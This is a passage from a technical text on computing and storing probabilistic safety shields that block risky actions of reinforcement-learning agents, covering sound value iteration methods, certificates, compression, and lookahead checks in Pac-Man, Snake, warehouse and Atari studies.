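For example, suppose a drone's only action is to hover while it waits for permission to land. In each step, it crashes with probability $10^{-7}$, lands safely with probability $3 \times 10^{-7}$ and otherwise keeps hovering. The true risk of a crash is 0.25. The first pass raises the computed risk from 0 to $10^{-7}$. This change is smaller than $10^{-6}$, so the program stops and reports a risk of $10^{-7}$. A program that waits for the relative change to fall below $10^{-6}$ gets closer, but it still stops too early. It reports a risk of 0.071 after about 841,000 passes.

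The same thing happens in real software. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran the model checkers PRISM and Storm on a small MDP in which the highest probability of reaching a certain state is 0.75. With the precision set to $10^{-6}$, both programs returned 0.7248. A precision of $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497, which is closer, but the output doesn't show how large the error is. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, also found wrong results on some standard benchmarks, although value iteration was accurate on most.

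Calculating the number of passes in advance doesn't help much. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), the number that guarantees a given accuracy is exponential, even though far fewer are usually enough. The paper also notes that no one knew a stopping rule with a guarantee until a few years earlier, and that model checkers had all worked without one.

Könighofer and colleagues require an upper bound on the risk wherever a program can't compute it exactly, because a lower bound is not enough for a shield. Three methods provide such upper bounds.

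**Interval iteration** runs value iteration twice. One run starts from 0 and rises, while the other falls, starting from 1 for every state that is not obviously safe. The true risk always lies between the two, so the program can stop when they are close enough. This can be slow, and took about 300,000 passes in Quatmann and Katoen's example.

The upper run can also get stuck, because it starts with a risk of 1 everywhere. On Road, "slow" leads back to Road, so its risk is also 1, and no later pass changes this. The program therefore first has to find the states from which some policy is certain to avoid a crash, and set their risk to 0. It can find them by checking which transitions are possible, without using their probabilities. Once Road has a risk of 0, the upper run gives P3 the correct risk of 0.2. Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that this preparation is enough for lowest probabilities,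 the kind a shield needs. For highest probabilities, the program must also merge groups of states in which the agent can stay forever, which takes more memory.

**Sound value iteration**, the method of Quatmann and Katoen, usually needs fewer passes. It tracks two numbers for each state whose outcome is still open: the probability $x$ of a crash within $k$ steps, and the probability $y$ that the outcome is still open after $k$ steps. First take a system without a choice of actions, and let $r$ be the risk in the most dangerous open state. A crash from there happens either within $k$ steps or later, from some open state whose risk is at most $r$. So

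$$r \leq x + y\,r, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r \leq \frac{x}{1-y}.$$

The most dangerous state is unknown, so the program takes the largest value of $x/(1-y)$ over all open states as the upper bound and the smallest as a lower bound. For the hovering drone, one pass gives $x = 10^{-7}$ and $1-y = 4 \times 10^{-7}$, and both bounds are exactly 0.25. When there is a choice of actions, the best action over $k$ steps may not be the best one later, so the algorithm must also check that its choices remain optimal for the bound it uses. On 130 benchmark problems, the method was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration.

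**Optimistic value iteration** starts with ordinary value iteration, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and then tries to prove the guess. Let $u(s)$ be the guessed risk of each state, with $u = 1$ for unsafe states and no negative values. The guess is a valid upper bound if, for every safe state,

$$\min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,u(s') \leq u(s).$$

To see why, suppose an agent always takes the action with the smallest sum. The average value of $u$ at its next state is never higher than the value at its current state. Since $u$ becomes 1 if the agent crashes, the probability of a crash can't exceed the value of $u$ at the start, or the average would have risen.

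For the hovering drone, the guess $u = 0.3$ gives $10^{-7} + (1 - 4 \times 10^{-7}) \times 0.3$, which is slightly less than 0.3, so the proof succeeds. The guess 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.2, so the program has to try a higher number. In Hartmanns and Kaminski's experiments, the proof usually increased the running time of ordinary value iteration by less than half. The method isn't certain to finish, but it finished on every model they tested.

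| Method, for the hovering drone | Passes | Result (true risk 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| From below, until the change is under $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| From below, until the relative change is under $10^{-6}$ | 841,000 | 0.071 |
| Interval iteration, to a width of 0.001 | 17 million | between 0.2498 and 0.2508 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.25 |
| Proof of the guess 0.3 | 1 | at most 0.3 |

Two default settings of these methods don't suit a shield. The programs return the midpoint between the lower and upper bounds, which may be below the true risk, so the designer should store the upper bound instead. They may also stop when the result for the initial state is precise enough, but a shield uses the values for all states, and loose upper bounds elsewhere would make it block more than necessary. A shield with a relative threshold needs both bounds. To be sure that $\delta \cdot Q(s,a)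 \leq V(s)$, it has to check that $\delta$ times the upper bound on the action risk $Q(s,a)$ is at most the lower bound on the state risk $V(s)$.

### Checking the finished table

The software can also contain ordinary mistakes. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list programming bugs, unnoticed errors in algorithms, rounding errors and faults in external libraries. They have the model checker output a certificate, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check. For an upper bound on the lowest risk, the certificate is the table $u$, and the program checks the inequality above.

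This is convenient for a shield because the check takes about as much work as one pass of value iteration and doesn't depend on how the table was computed. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and generated a checker from that proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates. A certificate shows only that the numbers are right for the given model.

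With a fixed horizon of $h$ steps, the computation stops after $h$ passes, which give the $h$-step risk exactly apart from rounding. These values are lower bounds on the risk over an unlimited horizon, so a table for $h = 15$ can't support a claim about the whole life of the system.

### The Pac-Man study

Jansen and colleagues computed a shield for a Pac-Man maze whose safety model was too large for a single run of value iteration. Leaving out the dots had reduced the number of states from $10^{50}$ to about $10^{12}$, but storing one 4-byte number for each state would still take 4 terabytes, and their computer had 16 gigabytes of memory.

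They therefore built the shield piece by piece, in effect carrying out a lookahead check for each position in advance. For each position, the program generated only the states that the game could reach within the ten-step horizon, computed the risk of each of Pac-Man's moves with Storm and saved the results. Many of these smaller models had around a million states. The relative threshold never blocks the safest action, so shielding one state doesn't change the lowest achievable risk in any other. The pieces can therefore be computed independently, and several processors can share the work.

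To reduce the work further, the program left out ghosts too far away to reach Pac-Man within ten steps and computed the risk from each remaining ghost separately.

| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking calls | Time (s) | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | 1% | 7% |
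| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | 0% | 0% |

The largest maze took about five and a half hours on one processor core. Its 269,426 calls are far too few to cover $10^{12}$ states individually, but the count is consistent with a table covering the positions of Pac-Man and one ghost at a time. If the maze has about 260 open cells, Pac-Man and four ghosts have $260^5$, or about $10^{12}$, joint positions, while treating each ghost separately gives $4 \times 260^2$, or about 270,000. The figure of $10^{12}$ therefore describes the game that the shield is meant to cover, and the program probably computed risks for far fewer situations. Comparing shields by the number of states they "handle" requires knowing which of these two counts is reported.

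The win rates come from 300 training games, in which a simple learning program chose a random move 5% of the time. They fall as ghosts are added, but the mazes also get larger, so the table doesn't show how much of the decline the ghosts caused. Pac-Man also has to collect every dot to win, so the win rates don't measure safety alone. In the largest maze, the average score rose from −129 to 340 with the shield, although Pac-Man never won. Each dot was worth 10 points, so he presumably survived long enough to collect more.

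The same paper's warehouse experiment shows that a shield doesn't always need a table for the whole model. Jansen and colleagues computed risks only for the crossings closest to the exit, where the forklifts crowd together. The forklift completed its task in 16% of training runs without a shield, in 31% with two shielded crossings and in 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight crossings made little difference.

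### What current tools can handle

In 2025, Könighofer and colleagues wrote that state-of-the-art shielding can handle "billions of states". They cite the 2020 conference version of the Pac-Man study by Jansen and colleagues for this, so the statement gives little information about progress since 2020.

Memory is the main limit on a single computation. Hartmanns and Kaminski found that their program spent most of its time generating the states of a model, not computing probabilities. Several models filled the computer's 8 gigabytes of memory before they were large enough for value iteration to take more than a second. If each state has four actions and each action has three possible next states, there are 12 transitions per state. At 12 bytes per transition, 8 for the probability and 4 for the number of the next state, a model with a million states takes about 144 megabytes, which fits on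 a laptop, and one with a billion takes about 144 gigabytes, which needs a large server. A model with $10^{12}$ states would need well over 100 terabytes, so the designer has to divide it into pieces, group states or avoid listing the transitions explicitly.

Tools have improved more clearly in other ways. They now offer upper bounds and certificates, and they accept more kinds of model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) shows how to describe an MDP in ordinary Python code and how to analyse interval MDPs with Storm, so a designer can compute worst-case risks from probability ranges without writing a new solver. Its running example, a children's board game with about 22,500 states, is meant for teaching and is far smaller than the models Storm can handle.

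Their software builds the model by starting from an initial state and following every possible transition until it finds no new states. This keeps the table small, but states that are unreachable in the model have no entry. The real system may still reach one, for instance if someone has put a pallet where the model has none. The shield then has to use its fallback instead of treating the missing entry as "no known risk".

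### Four ways to store the result

The simplest stored shield is a table with a risk value for every state and action. Jansen and colleagues used such a table, which allowed them to change the threshold δ during operation. When the agent stopped making progress, the program lowered δ to permit more actions, and it restored the old value once progress resumed.

Alternatively, the device can store one value per state, $V_{h-1}(s)$, and compute the action risks when the agent needs them. The shield looks up the values of the possible next states and averages them according to the recursion. With four actions and three next states each, this takes 12 lookups per decision. The device also needs the transition probabilities. If a short formula gives them, as it might for a drone in a steady wind, this form takes a quarter of the memory of the full table. If the device has to store them as a list,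 the list alone is larger than the full table.

The designer can also apply the threshold in advance and store only one bit per action, for "allow" or "block". This takes very little memory, but it discards the difference between a blocked action with a risk of 0.011 and one with a risk of 0.9. The designer therefore needs the original risk values to change ε later, for example from 0.01 to 0.02. If all four actions in a state exceed the threshold, the safest one can't be identified from their bits either, but the designer can store its number in two more bits.

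A decision tree replaces the table with a series of questions, such as whether the speed is below 2 metres per second. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf with the stored result. The tree's size depends on its number of leaves, which can be small if neighbouring states have the same allowed actions.

The following sizes are for four actions and 4 bytes per risk value. The sizes of the explicit transition lists are also based on three next states per action and 8 bytes per transition. With $10^{12}$ states, each transition takes 12 bytes because the state numbers no longer fit into 4 bytes.

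| Form | 10^6 states | 10^9 states | 10^12 states | Can the threshold change later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk per state and action | 16 MB | 16 GB | 16 TB | yes |
| One risk per state, transitions from a formula | 4 MB | 4 GB | 4 TB | yes |
| One risk per state, transitions in a list | 100 MB | 100 GB | 148 TB | yes |
| One bit per action | 0.5 MB | 0.5 GB | 0.5 TB | no |
| Decision tree with 10,000 leaves | 0.3 MB | 0.3 MB | 0.3 MB | only if the leaves store risks |

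The last row assumes a tree of roughly 20,000 nodes at 16 bytes each. The memory figure is the same for every model size because the table assumes a fixed number of leaves. In practice, a model with more variables usually needs more leaves, and no formula gives the number in advance.

Storing each risk in one byte is a useful compromise between the full table and the bits. A byte can represent 256 values. One can stand for a risk of exactly 0, and the other 255 can be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-8}$ to 1, so that each is about 7.5% higher than the one before. The designer rounds every risk up to the next value. The table shrinks to a quarter of its size, 4 gigabytes for a billion states, and the operator can still change the threshold. For risks above $10^{-8}$, the only drawback is that the shield overstates them by up to 7.5%.

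Many states may have no risk within the horizon, for example when every other vehicle is too far away. The shield can then store only the states where some action has a risk above 0. If these make up 2% of a billion states, and each entry takes 8 bytes to identify the state and 16 for its four risks, the list takes 480 megabytes instead of 16 gigabytes. But a missing entry can mean either that the risk is 0 or that the model never included the state. One additional bit per possible state, 125 megabytes in total, distinguishes the two cases.

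### Choosing better coordinates

For a system with continuous positions and speeds, the designer can often save much more by changing how the grid divides them. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* for the older yes-or-no kind of shield, which aims for absolute safety.

They illustrate the problem with an object that circles an obstacle without ever touching it. A square grid in ordinary coordinates fits the circular path badly. A cell that contains safe states may also contain a state from which the object moves into a cell that overlaps the obstacle. The computation then has to mark the whole cell as unsafe, and in the next pass it marks the cells that lead to it. With a coarse grid, every cell ends up marked unsafe. If the grid instead uses the angle and the distance from the centre, the object always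 stays in the same ring of cells, and the computation marks only the ring around the obstacle.

Their second example is a ball that a player has to keep bouncing. The ball's position and velocity change constantly while it is in the air, but its mechanical energy doesn't, so a grid of energy and velocity needs far fewer cells than one of position and velocity. For the third example, a cart balancing a pole, they knew of no such constant quantity. They ran a rough version of the computation for three steps, which gave an upper and a lower boundary where the allowed actions change. They then fitted a curve to the average of the two boundaries and used the offset from that curve as a new coordinate.

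| Model | Cells, original grid | Cells, new grid | Tree nodes, original grid | Tree nodes, new grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 4,913 | 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 940 | 49 |
| Cart and pole | 900 | 400 | 99 | 32 |

The change also saved time, because the program had fewer cells to process. Computing the shield took 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes for the ball, and 10 seconds instead of 161 for the satellite. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye to make the old and new shields look similar, so the ratios between the old and new figures are only a rough guide. The two shields for a model also don't allow exactly the same actions.

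A poor choice of coordinates can make every cell unsafe. For the ball, energy and velocity work, but energy and position don't, because they don't show whether the ball is moving up or down. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also safe in the original ones. The proof assumes that the program finds every cell the system can reach from a given cell. Their implementation looks for these cells by simulating the system from a sample of starting points, so it can miss some.

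For a probabilistic shield, the designer would have to compute the new grid's risk using the upper bounds for grouped states described earlier. The same idea should help here too, because fewer cells would mix safe and dangerous states, but these experiments didn't measure that benefit.

### Merging cells into a decision tree

A good choice of coordinates reduces the work of computing the shield. A decision tree only saves storage once the full table has been computed, so it doesn't help if the table is too large to compute.

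*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that computes a shield on a fine grid and saves it to a file. A separate program, CAAP, then compresses the shield. CAAP picks a cell and extends it into a larger rectangular region, one direction at a time, as long as all the cells inside have the same allowed actions. The region must not overlap one that is already finished, and it must not cut an existing region so that the remainder is no longer a rectangle. When the region can't grow further, CAAP moves on to the next cell. The compressed shield isn't always the smallest possible, but it allows the same actions as the original grid in every state.

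| Model | Cells | Regions | Time to compute | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Voltage converter | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

For the ball, there are 481 times fewer regions than cells, but the tree's memory saving over an efficient table is much smaller. The player has two actions, so storing one bit per action for each cell takes 358 kilobytes for the whole grid. A tree with 2,972 leaves has 5,943 nodes and takes about 95 kilobytes at 16 bytes per node, which is less than four times smaller. A sensible table would also leave out the half of the cells that represent a ball that has already stopped, since these are always unsafe. The tree would still be smaller, which may determine whether the shield fits on a device with very little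 memory.

Combining the two methods works best. With energy as a coordinate, UPPAAL COSHY needed only 1,300 cells for the ball and computed the shield in 5 seconds. CAAP could then reduce the shield to 79 regions.

UPPAAL COSHY also finds the possible transitions by simulation, so neither its shields nor the compressed versions are proven safe. In tests of 10,000 runs per model, no run was unsafe. For the ball, this means the probability of an unsafe run is below 0.00053 with 99% confidence. This is good evidence of safety, but much weaker than the absolute guarantee this type of shield is meant to provide.

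These shields are easy to compress because they store allowed actions rather than risk values. Two neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, but their risks might be 0.0031 and 0.0032, and a tree that reproduces both numbers exactly can't merge them. To make a probabilistic shield compact, a designer can divide the risks into a few bands, for example with limits at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, and merge cells whose actions fall into the same bands. The operator can then switch between those three thresholds but can't choose any other, such as 0.02.

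### Lossy compression and ACAS Xu

An exact compression returns the same answer as the table for every state, so any proof about the table also applies to the compressed version. The designer only has to confirm that the two agree, which a program can do by checking each state once.

Lossy compression changes some lookup results, and a low average error is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a compressed table of a million states is correct everywhere except in one, where an action has a risk of 0.3 and the table gives 0.005. The average error for that action is only 0.0000003, but with ε = 0.01 the shield allows the action in that state. An agent that learns to maximize its reward may even seek out the state if the action yields a high reward.

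The best-known case of such compression is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as an MDP and solved it in advance. The resulting table gives a score for each of five pieces of advice: turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or do nothing because there is no conflict. The scores combine the danger of a collision with a penalty for unnecessary manoeuvres, so they aren't probabilities, and the system chooses the advice itself instead of filtering another agent's actions. But the table poses the same storage problem as a shield, because it takes more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware.

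In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which reduced the storage by a factor of about 1,000. Since the system follows the advice with the best score, they designed the training to preserve the ranking of the advice as well as the scores themselves. In simulated encounters, the network performed about as well as the table.

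Simulations cover only a finite number of encounters, however, and the network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore developed *Reluplex*, a program that can prove statements about all inputs in a given range. They applied it to a version of ACAS Xu made up of 45 small networks and proved several expected properties, but they also found inputs that violated others. For example, when the previous advice was "weak left" and the aircraft were far apart vertically, the network was expected to repeat that advice or report no conflict, but for some inputs it did neither.

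For a shield with a finite number of states, the new proof can be much simpler. If the original table is still available, a program can compare it with the compressed one and find $d$, the largest amount by which any compressed risk falls below its original value. The shield then adds $d$ to every compressed value before it applies the threshold. With $d = 0.002$ and ε = 0.01, it would allow actions with a compressed risk of up to 0.008. With the faulty state above, $d$ would be 0.295 and the shield would block everything, so the designer would have to store that state separately with its correct value. Rounding up is easiest because it guarantees that $d$ is 0.

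Without the original table, the designer can apply the inequality from optimistic value iteration directly to the compressed state risks $u$. If it holds in every state, they are valid upper bounds, however the compression produced them. If it fails by at most $c$ in any state, the values still give a bound for a limited horizon:

$$V_h(s) \leq u(s) + hc.$$

The bound follows by induction on $h$. It holds for $h = 0$ because $u$ is at least 0 everywhere and 1 in unsafe states, and each further step of the recursion adds at most $c$. For a horizon of 10 and $c = 0.0002$, the designer must add 0.002 to the compressed state risks. The check needs the transition probabilities of the safety model and one pass over all its states. The designer can run it on a large computer before loading the small table onto the drone.

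## Checking actions by lookahead during operation

A lookahead check needs no precomputed table, but it has to finish before the agent must act. Könighofer and colleagues therefore run the check between decisions. For example, while a warehouse robot drives down a corridor, the check computes which turns at the next junction are too risky.

### From one junction to the next

Suppose a robot leaves junction A, needs six steps to reach junction B, and shares the floor with one forklift. The horizon is 15 steps. The method then works as follows:

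1. As soon as the robot has left A, the program takes the current positions and directions of the robot and the forklift as the starting state.
2. It adds every state that the two can reach during the six steps to B. Only the forklift makes choices in this phase, and the safety model gives a probability for each. The robot is certain to arrive at B, but the forklift may be in any of several places by then.
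3. From each of these situations, the program adds every state that the two can reach in another 15 steps. The robot now makes choices too, so the program keeps all of its options at every junction.
4. Working backwards from the last step, the program computes the lowest possible probability of a collision for each turn that the robot could take at B.
5. It applies the threshold and blocks the turns that fail. Könighofer and colleagues normally use a relative threshold. They also describe an absolute one, with the safest turn as the fallback.
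6. If the forklift makes a turn before the robot arrives, the program repeats the calculation from the new situation.

The 15 steps start at B, so this small model covers 21 steps in all. Because each state includes the number of steps since the start, no sequence of moves can lead back to an earlier state. A single backward pass therefore gives the exact risk within the horizon, apart from rounding, without a stopping rule.

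The update in step 6 matters because the first result is an average over everything the forklift might do on the way. Suppose the forklift enters the corridor to the left of B with probability 0.01, in which case a robot that turned left would hit it with probability 0.5, and that turning left is otherwise harmless. The risk of "left" is then 0.005, which is below a threshold of 0.01, so the shield allows the turn. If the forklift does enter the corridor, the risk rises to 0.5, but a shield that kept the old result would still allow the turn.

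The update takes little computation because the program can start from the risks that the backward pass has already produced for every state in the small model, including those in which the forklift has entered the corridor. Könighofer and colleagues add that a turn with a risk of 0 never needs an update, since it is safe whatever the forklift does.

### What determines the cost

The program builds only the part of the model that the robot and the forklift can reach within the horizon, so a warehouse with ten thousand junctions takes no longer to check than one with a hundred if they can reach equally many junctions in both. The amount of computation depends on how many choices fit into the horizon and how many agents make them.

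Suppose junctions are five steps apart and each offers three turns. Within 20 steps, the robot and the forklift each make four choices, which gives $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations of routes. Within 30 steps, each makes six choices, which gives $3^{12} = 531{,}441$. Adding a second forklift also gives 531,441 combinations within 20 steps.

Many routes lead to the same place, and the program can merge them if the state contains only positions. On an open grid, an agent that moves at most one cell per step can reach no more than $2h^2 + 2h + 1$ cells within $h$ steps, which is 221 cells for $h = 10$ and 841 for $h = 20$. The following table shows how many combinations of positions this allows.

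| Agents near each other | h = 10 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and 1 other | 49,000 | 707,000 |
| Robot and 2 others | 10.8 million | 595 million |
| Robot and 3 others | 2.4 billion | 500 billion |

With merging, doubling the horizon for two agents multiplies the number of combinations by about 14, while each additional agent multiplies it by several hundred. An agent more than $2h$ cells away can't meet the robot within $h$ steps, so the program can leave it out.

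Merging helps less when the state must record the route. In the game Snake, a snake's body lies along the path it has taken, so two routes to the same cell can leave the snake in different states. For two snakes of length $l$, Könighofer and colleagues estimate that the number of states grows at most in proportion to $h \cdot l^{\,n_a + n_e}$, where $n_a$ and $n_e$ are the numbers of decision points each snake can reach within the horizon. The size of the map doesn't appear in the formula, but a longer horizon raises the exponent.

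### The Snake study

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of Snake. Each snake moves through the corridors of a maze, and its player wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first or by cutting off the other snake. A learning agent controlled one snake, and a previously trained agent controlled the other. The shield was meant to prevent the learning agent's snake from hitting the other snake or its own body.

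They timed 200 shield computations with snakes of length 10 and 15 and horizons from 10 to 29. Each measurement includes building the small model and computing the risks.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 20 | under 1 s | about 3 s |
| close to 30 | over 10 s | minutes |

The computation time grew exponentially with the horizon. The length of the snakes made little difference, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with that length. This supports the claim that the computation time doesn't depend much on the size of the whole model.

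The games used a horizon of 15. The agent that trained and played with the shield won 96 out of 100 games, while the agent that did both without a shield won 54. The shielded agent lost no training games through collisions.

The agent's design probably explains part of this gap. The agent received only the distance to the next apple, so it could not learn to avoid the other snake. The shield made much less difference to winning in a later experiment, which used a different map, different rewards and a neural-network agent that received the positions of both snakes. This agent was trained without a shield, and it won 870 of 1,000 games when playing without one and 913 when playing with one.

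These figures come from a test of whether an agent can learn safe behaviour from its shield. Könighofer and colleagues trained the network in four ways, with rewards that encouraged it to cut off the other snake. Two of the four used an "informed shield", which blocks actions and penalizes the agent 100 points for each one. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield whose absolute threshold was 0.01.

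| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, threshold 0.01 | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.01 | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, threshold 0.5 | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four agents performed about equally well and lost only when the other snake ate its apples first. With the shield off, the agents trained with one did clearly worse than the agent trained without one. At a threshold of 0.01, the penalties closed less than half of this gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties come too early. An informed shield penalizes a move that might lead to a crash several moves later, which may make it harder for the agent to connect the penalty with the crash.

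### The comparison with six hours of precomputation

Könighofer and colleagues compare their lookahead times with the roughly six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed to precompute the shield for their largest Pac-Man maze. The comparison makes lookahead seem faster than it is. The six hours covered the whole game and were the total for about 269,000 small computations, or 0.07 seconds each, whereas each Snake time is for a single decision. The problems also differ. The Pac-Man shield had a horizon of 10 and treated four ghosts separately, while the Snake program looked up to 29 steps ahead and modelled two snakes together.

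Counting decisions would be fairer. If each lookahead also took 0.07 seconds, precomputation would need less total computing time once the agent had made more than about 269,000 decisions. A fleet of robots or a long training run can easily exceed that. But an agent that makes only a few thousand decisions, or works in a building whose layout changes every week, would never use most of the precomputed results.

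Könighofer and colleagues also argue that precomputing a shield with a horizon close to 30 would take days, because each of thousands of decision states would need more than ten seconds. At ten seconds each, one processor can handle 8,640 states a day, and several processors can share the work. The estimate also assumes that each state is computed separately. A recursion over the full model reuses each state's risk for all the states that lead to it, so it can be much faster if the model fits into memory. The full Snake model may well be too large for this because the snake's body has so many possible positions. Their conclusion could therefore be right for Snake, but the six hours for Pac-Man are weak evidence for it.

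Published running times for "online" shields may also measure something other than the time taken for a single decision. For example, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) reports how the running time of its "online construction" changes with the number of steps and the episode length used to construct the shield.

### Searching through a simulator

A lookahead check can also work without a written safety model if the designer has an accurate simulator. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used this approach for Atari 2600 games in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). The games' rules are hidden in the program code, but an emulator (software that imitates the console) can play out any sequence of actions from the current position.

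Once a game has started, the same position and action always lead to the same next position. The shield therefore doesn't need probabilities and only has to find a sequence of $H$ actions that avoids unsafe states. If $n$ actions are available at each step, there are up to $n^H$ sequences. The Atari controls allow 18 actions, so a search five steps ahead may have to try $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, sequences.

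The search is usually much shorter because the program first plays out the agent's own plan and tries other sequences only if that plan leads to an unsafe state. It then picks the action that the agent rates highest among those that begin a safe sequence. It also stores the unsafe sequences it has already found. The search takes longest in dangerous positions, where the agent's own plan fails.

The formal definition requires only one safe sequence after an action, although the paper's introduction describes a stricter rule that every sequence must be safe. One safe sequence is enough in a deterministic game, because the agent can follow it, but not in a random environment, where an action that leads to a crash nine times out of ten still has a safe sequence after it.

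Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. Without a shield, every agent they tested violated 24 of them. They added a shield with $H = 5$ to two of the agents, DQN and IQN, and ran each from 30 starting positions per property. With the shield, both agents satisfied all the properties they call shallow, which are those where a safe way out exists at some point in the ten frames before a violation.

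The shield did not remove dangers that lay further ahead. With or without it, 26 properties failed in every run for DQN and 21 for IQN. In Bowling, for instance, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw that caused the miss, far more than an exhaustive search can cover.

If the search finds no safe sequence, the shield lets the agent take its original action. Giacobbe and colleagues count this as bounded safety because their definition requires a safe action only where one exists, so an agent that satisfies it can still reach an unsafe state within five steps. In a deterministic game, the fallback does no harm because the violation is unavoidable. When outcomes are random, some unsafe actions can be far less risky than others, so the shield should choose the one with the lowest risk.

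### Sampling possible futures

When there are too many possible futures to examine, the program can simulate a random sample and count how many end in harm. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) adapted the Atari method to do this. Its shield simulates a fixed number of futures in a learned model of the environment and blocks an action if the share with a violation exceeds a threshold.

The amount of computation now depends mainly on the number and length of the simulated futures. Another forklift makes each simulation a little slower, but it doesn't multiply the number of states the program has to process. However, the result is an estimate with a sampling error.

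Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many futures a shield needs. If $e$ is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger one, the number of futures $m$ must satisfy

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2e^2}.$$

On Road, a shield with ε = 0.01 has to distinguish "fast", with its risk of 0.002, from actions above the limit. For $e = 0.005$ and δ = 0.01, the formula gives

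$$m \geq \frac{\ln 200}{2 \times 0.005^2} \approx 106{,}000$$

futures for each action. The shield then has to subtract the possible error from the limit and allow only actions with an estimated risk of at most 0.005. "Fast" would almost always pass.

For a small risk limit, a simpler test takes far fewer samples. The program simulates 459 futures and allows the action only if none of them contains a crash. If the true risk is 0.01 or more, the probability that all 459 end safely is at most $0.99^{459}$, which is just under 1%. But the test often blocks acceptable actions such as "Fast", which would pass only about 40% of the time.

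If an agent keeps proposing a blocked action, the program checks it with a new sample each time, and the action may eventually pass by chance. The program should therefore reuse its first result while the state stays the same.

In their Atari experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli set the risk limit to 0.1 and the acceptable error to 0.09, with 512 futures. An action passes if at most 5 futures contain a violation. If the model were exact, the estimate would be off by more than 0.09 in only about 1 in 2,000 checks. But they used a learned model, and their formula for learned models requires four times as many futures. By that formula, 512 futures leave about a 25% chance of an error above 0.09, provided the model is accurate enough at every step.

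The shielded agent trained once on each of five games, for 10 million moves. It committed fewer violations in all five than the same learning program without a shield. In Kung Fu Master the shield reduced violations from 427,476 to 10,936, but in Enduro only from 167,933 to 132,147. The agent had to learn the model during the same training, so the shield had little information to use at first.

Sampling also requires a rule for choosing the moves after the action being checked. The action risk $Q_h$ assumes the safest moves, but the program would have to search for them. In the 2023 study, the later moves follow the agent's own policy, so the result estimates what would happen if the shield never intervened again. On Road, even "slow" would look dangerous for an agent that prefers the shortcut, because the agent would take the shortcut one step later.

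*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes their newer shield, which instead uses a backup policy trained only for safety. It checks the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy. This risk can't be lower than $Q_h$, since the backup policy can't be safer than the safest policy. If the backup policy is poor, the shield blocks more actions than necessary, but it doesn't understate the risk. The backup policy also serves as the fallback, so the agent can make the moves that the calculation assumes.

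### Choosing the horizon

On Road, a three-step check detects the danger of the shortcut only once the robot is in P1. During operation, this failure appears as a sudden rise in the risk of the safest action, right after an action that passed the check and without any unusual event.

To distinguish such cases from bad luck, the program can log both $V_{h-1}$ and $V_h$ for each state the agent reaches. The risk of the approved action was an average of $V_{h-1}$ over the possible next states. In P1, $V_2 = 0$ and $V_3 = 0.2$, so the whole increase comes from looking one step further. If a forklift had made an unlikely turn instead, $V_{h-1}$ would already be high. Frequent differences between the two values are a sign that the horizon is too short.

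Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision points. The shortcut takes the robot back to Road after four steps, so this rule gives a horizon of at least 5, which is enough to include the crash. But the rule guarantees only that the calculation covers the next corridor, so a dead end two corridors further on may still lie beyond the horizon.

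Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assume that a sufficient horizon exists, meaning some number of steps $H^*$ within which every action that eventually exceeds the risk limit already does so. They give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake and will hit it within a bounded time. On Road, with a limit of 0.01, $H^*$ is 4.

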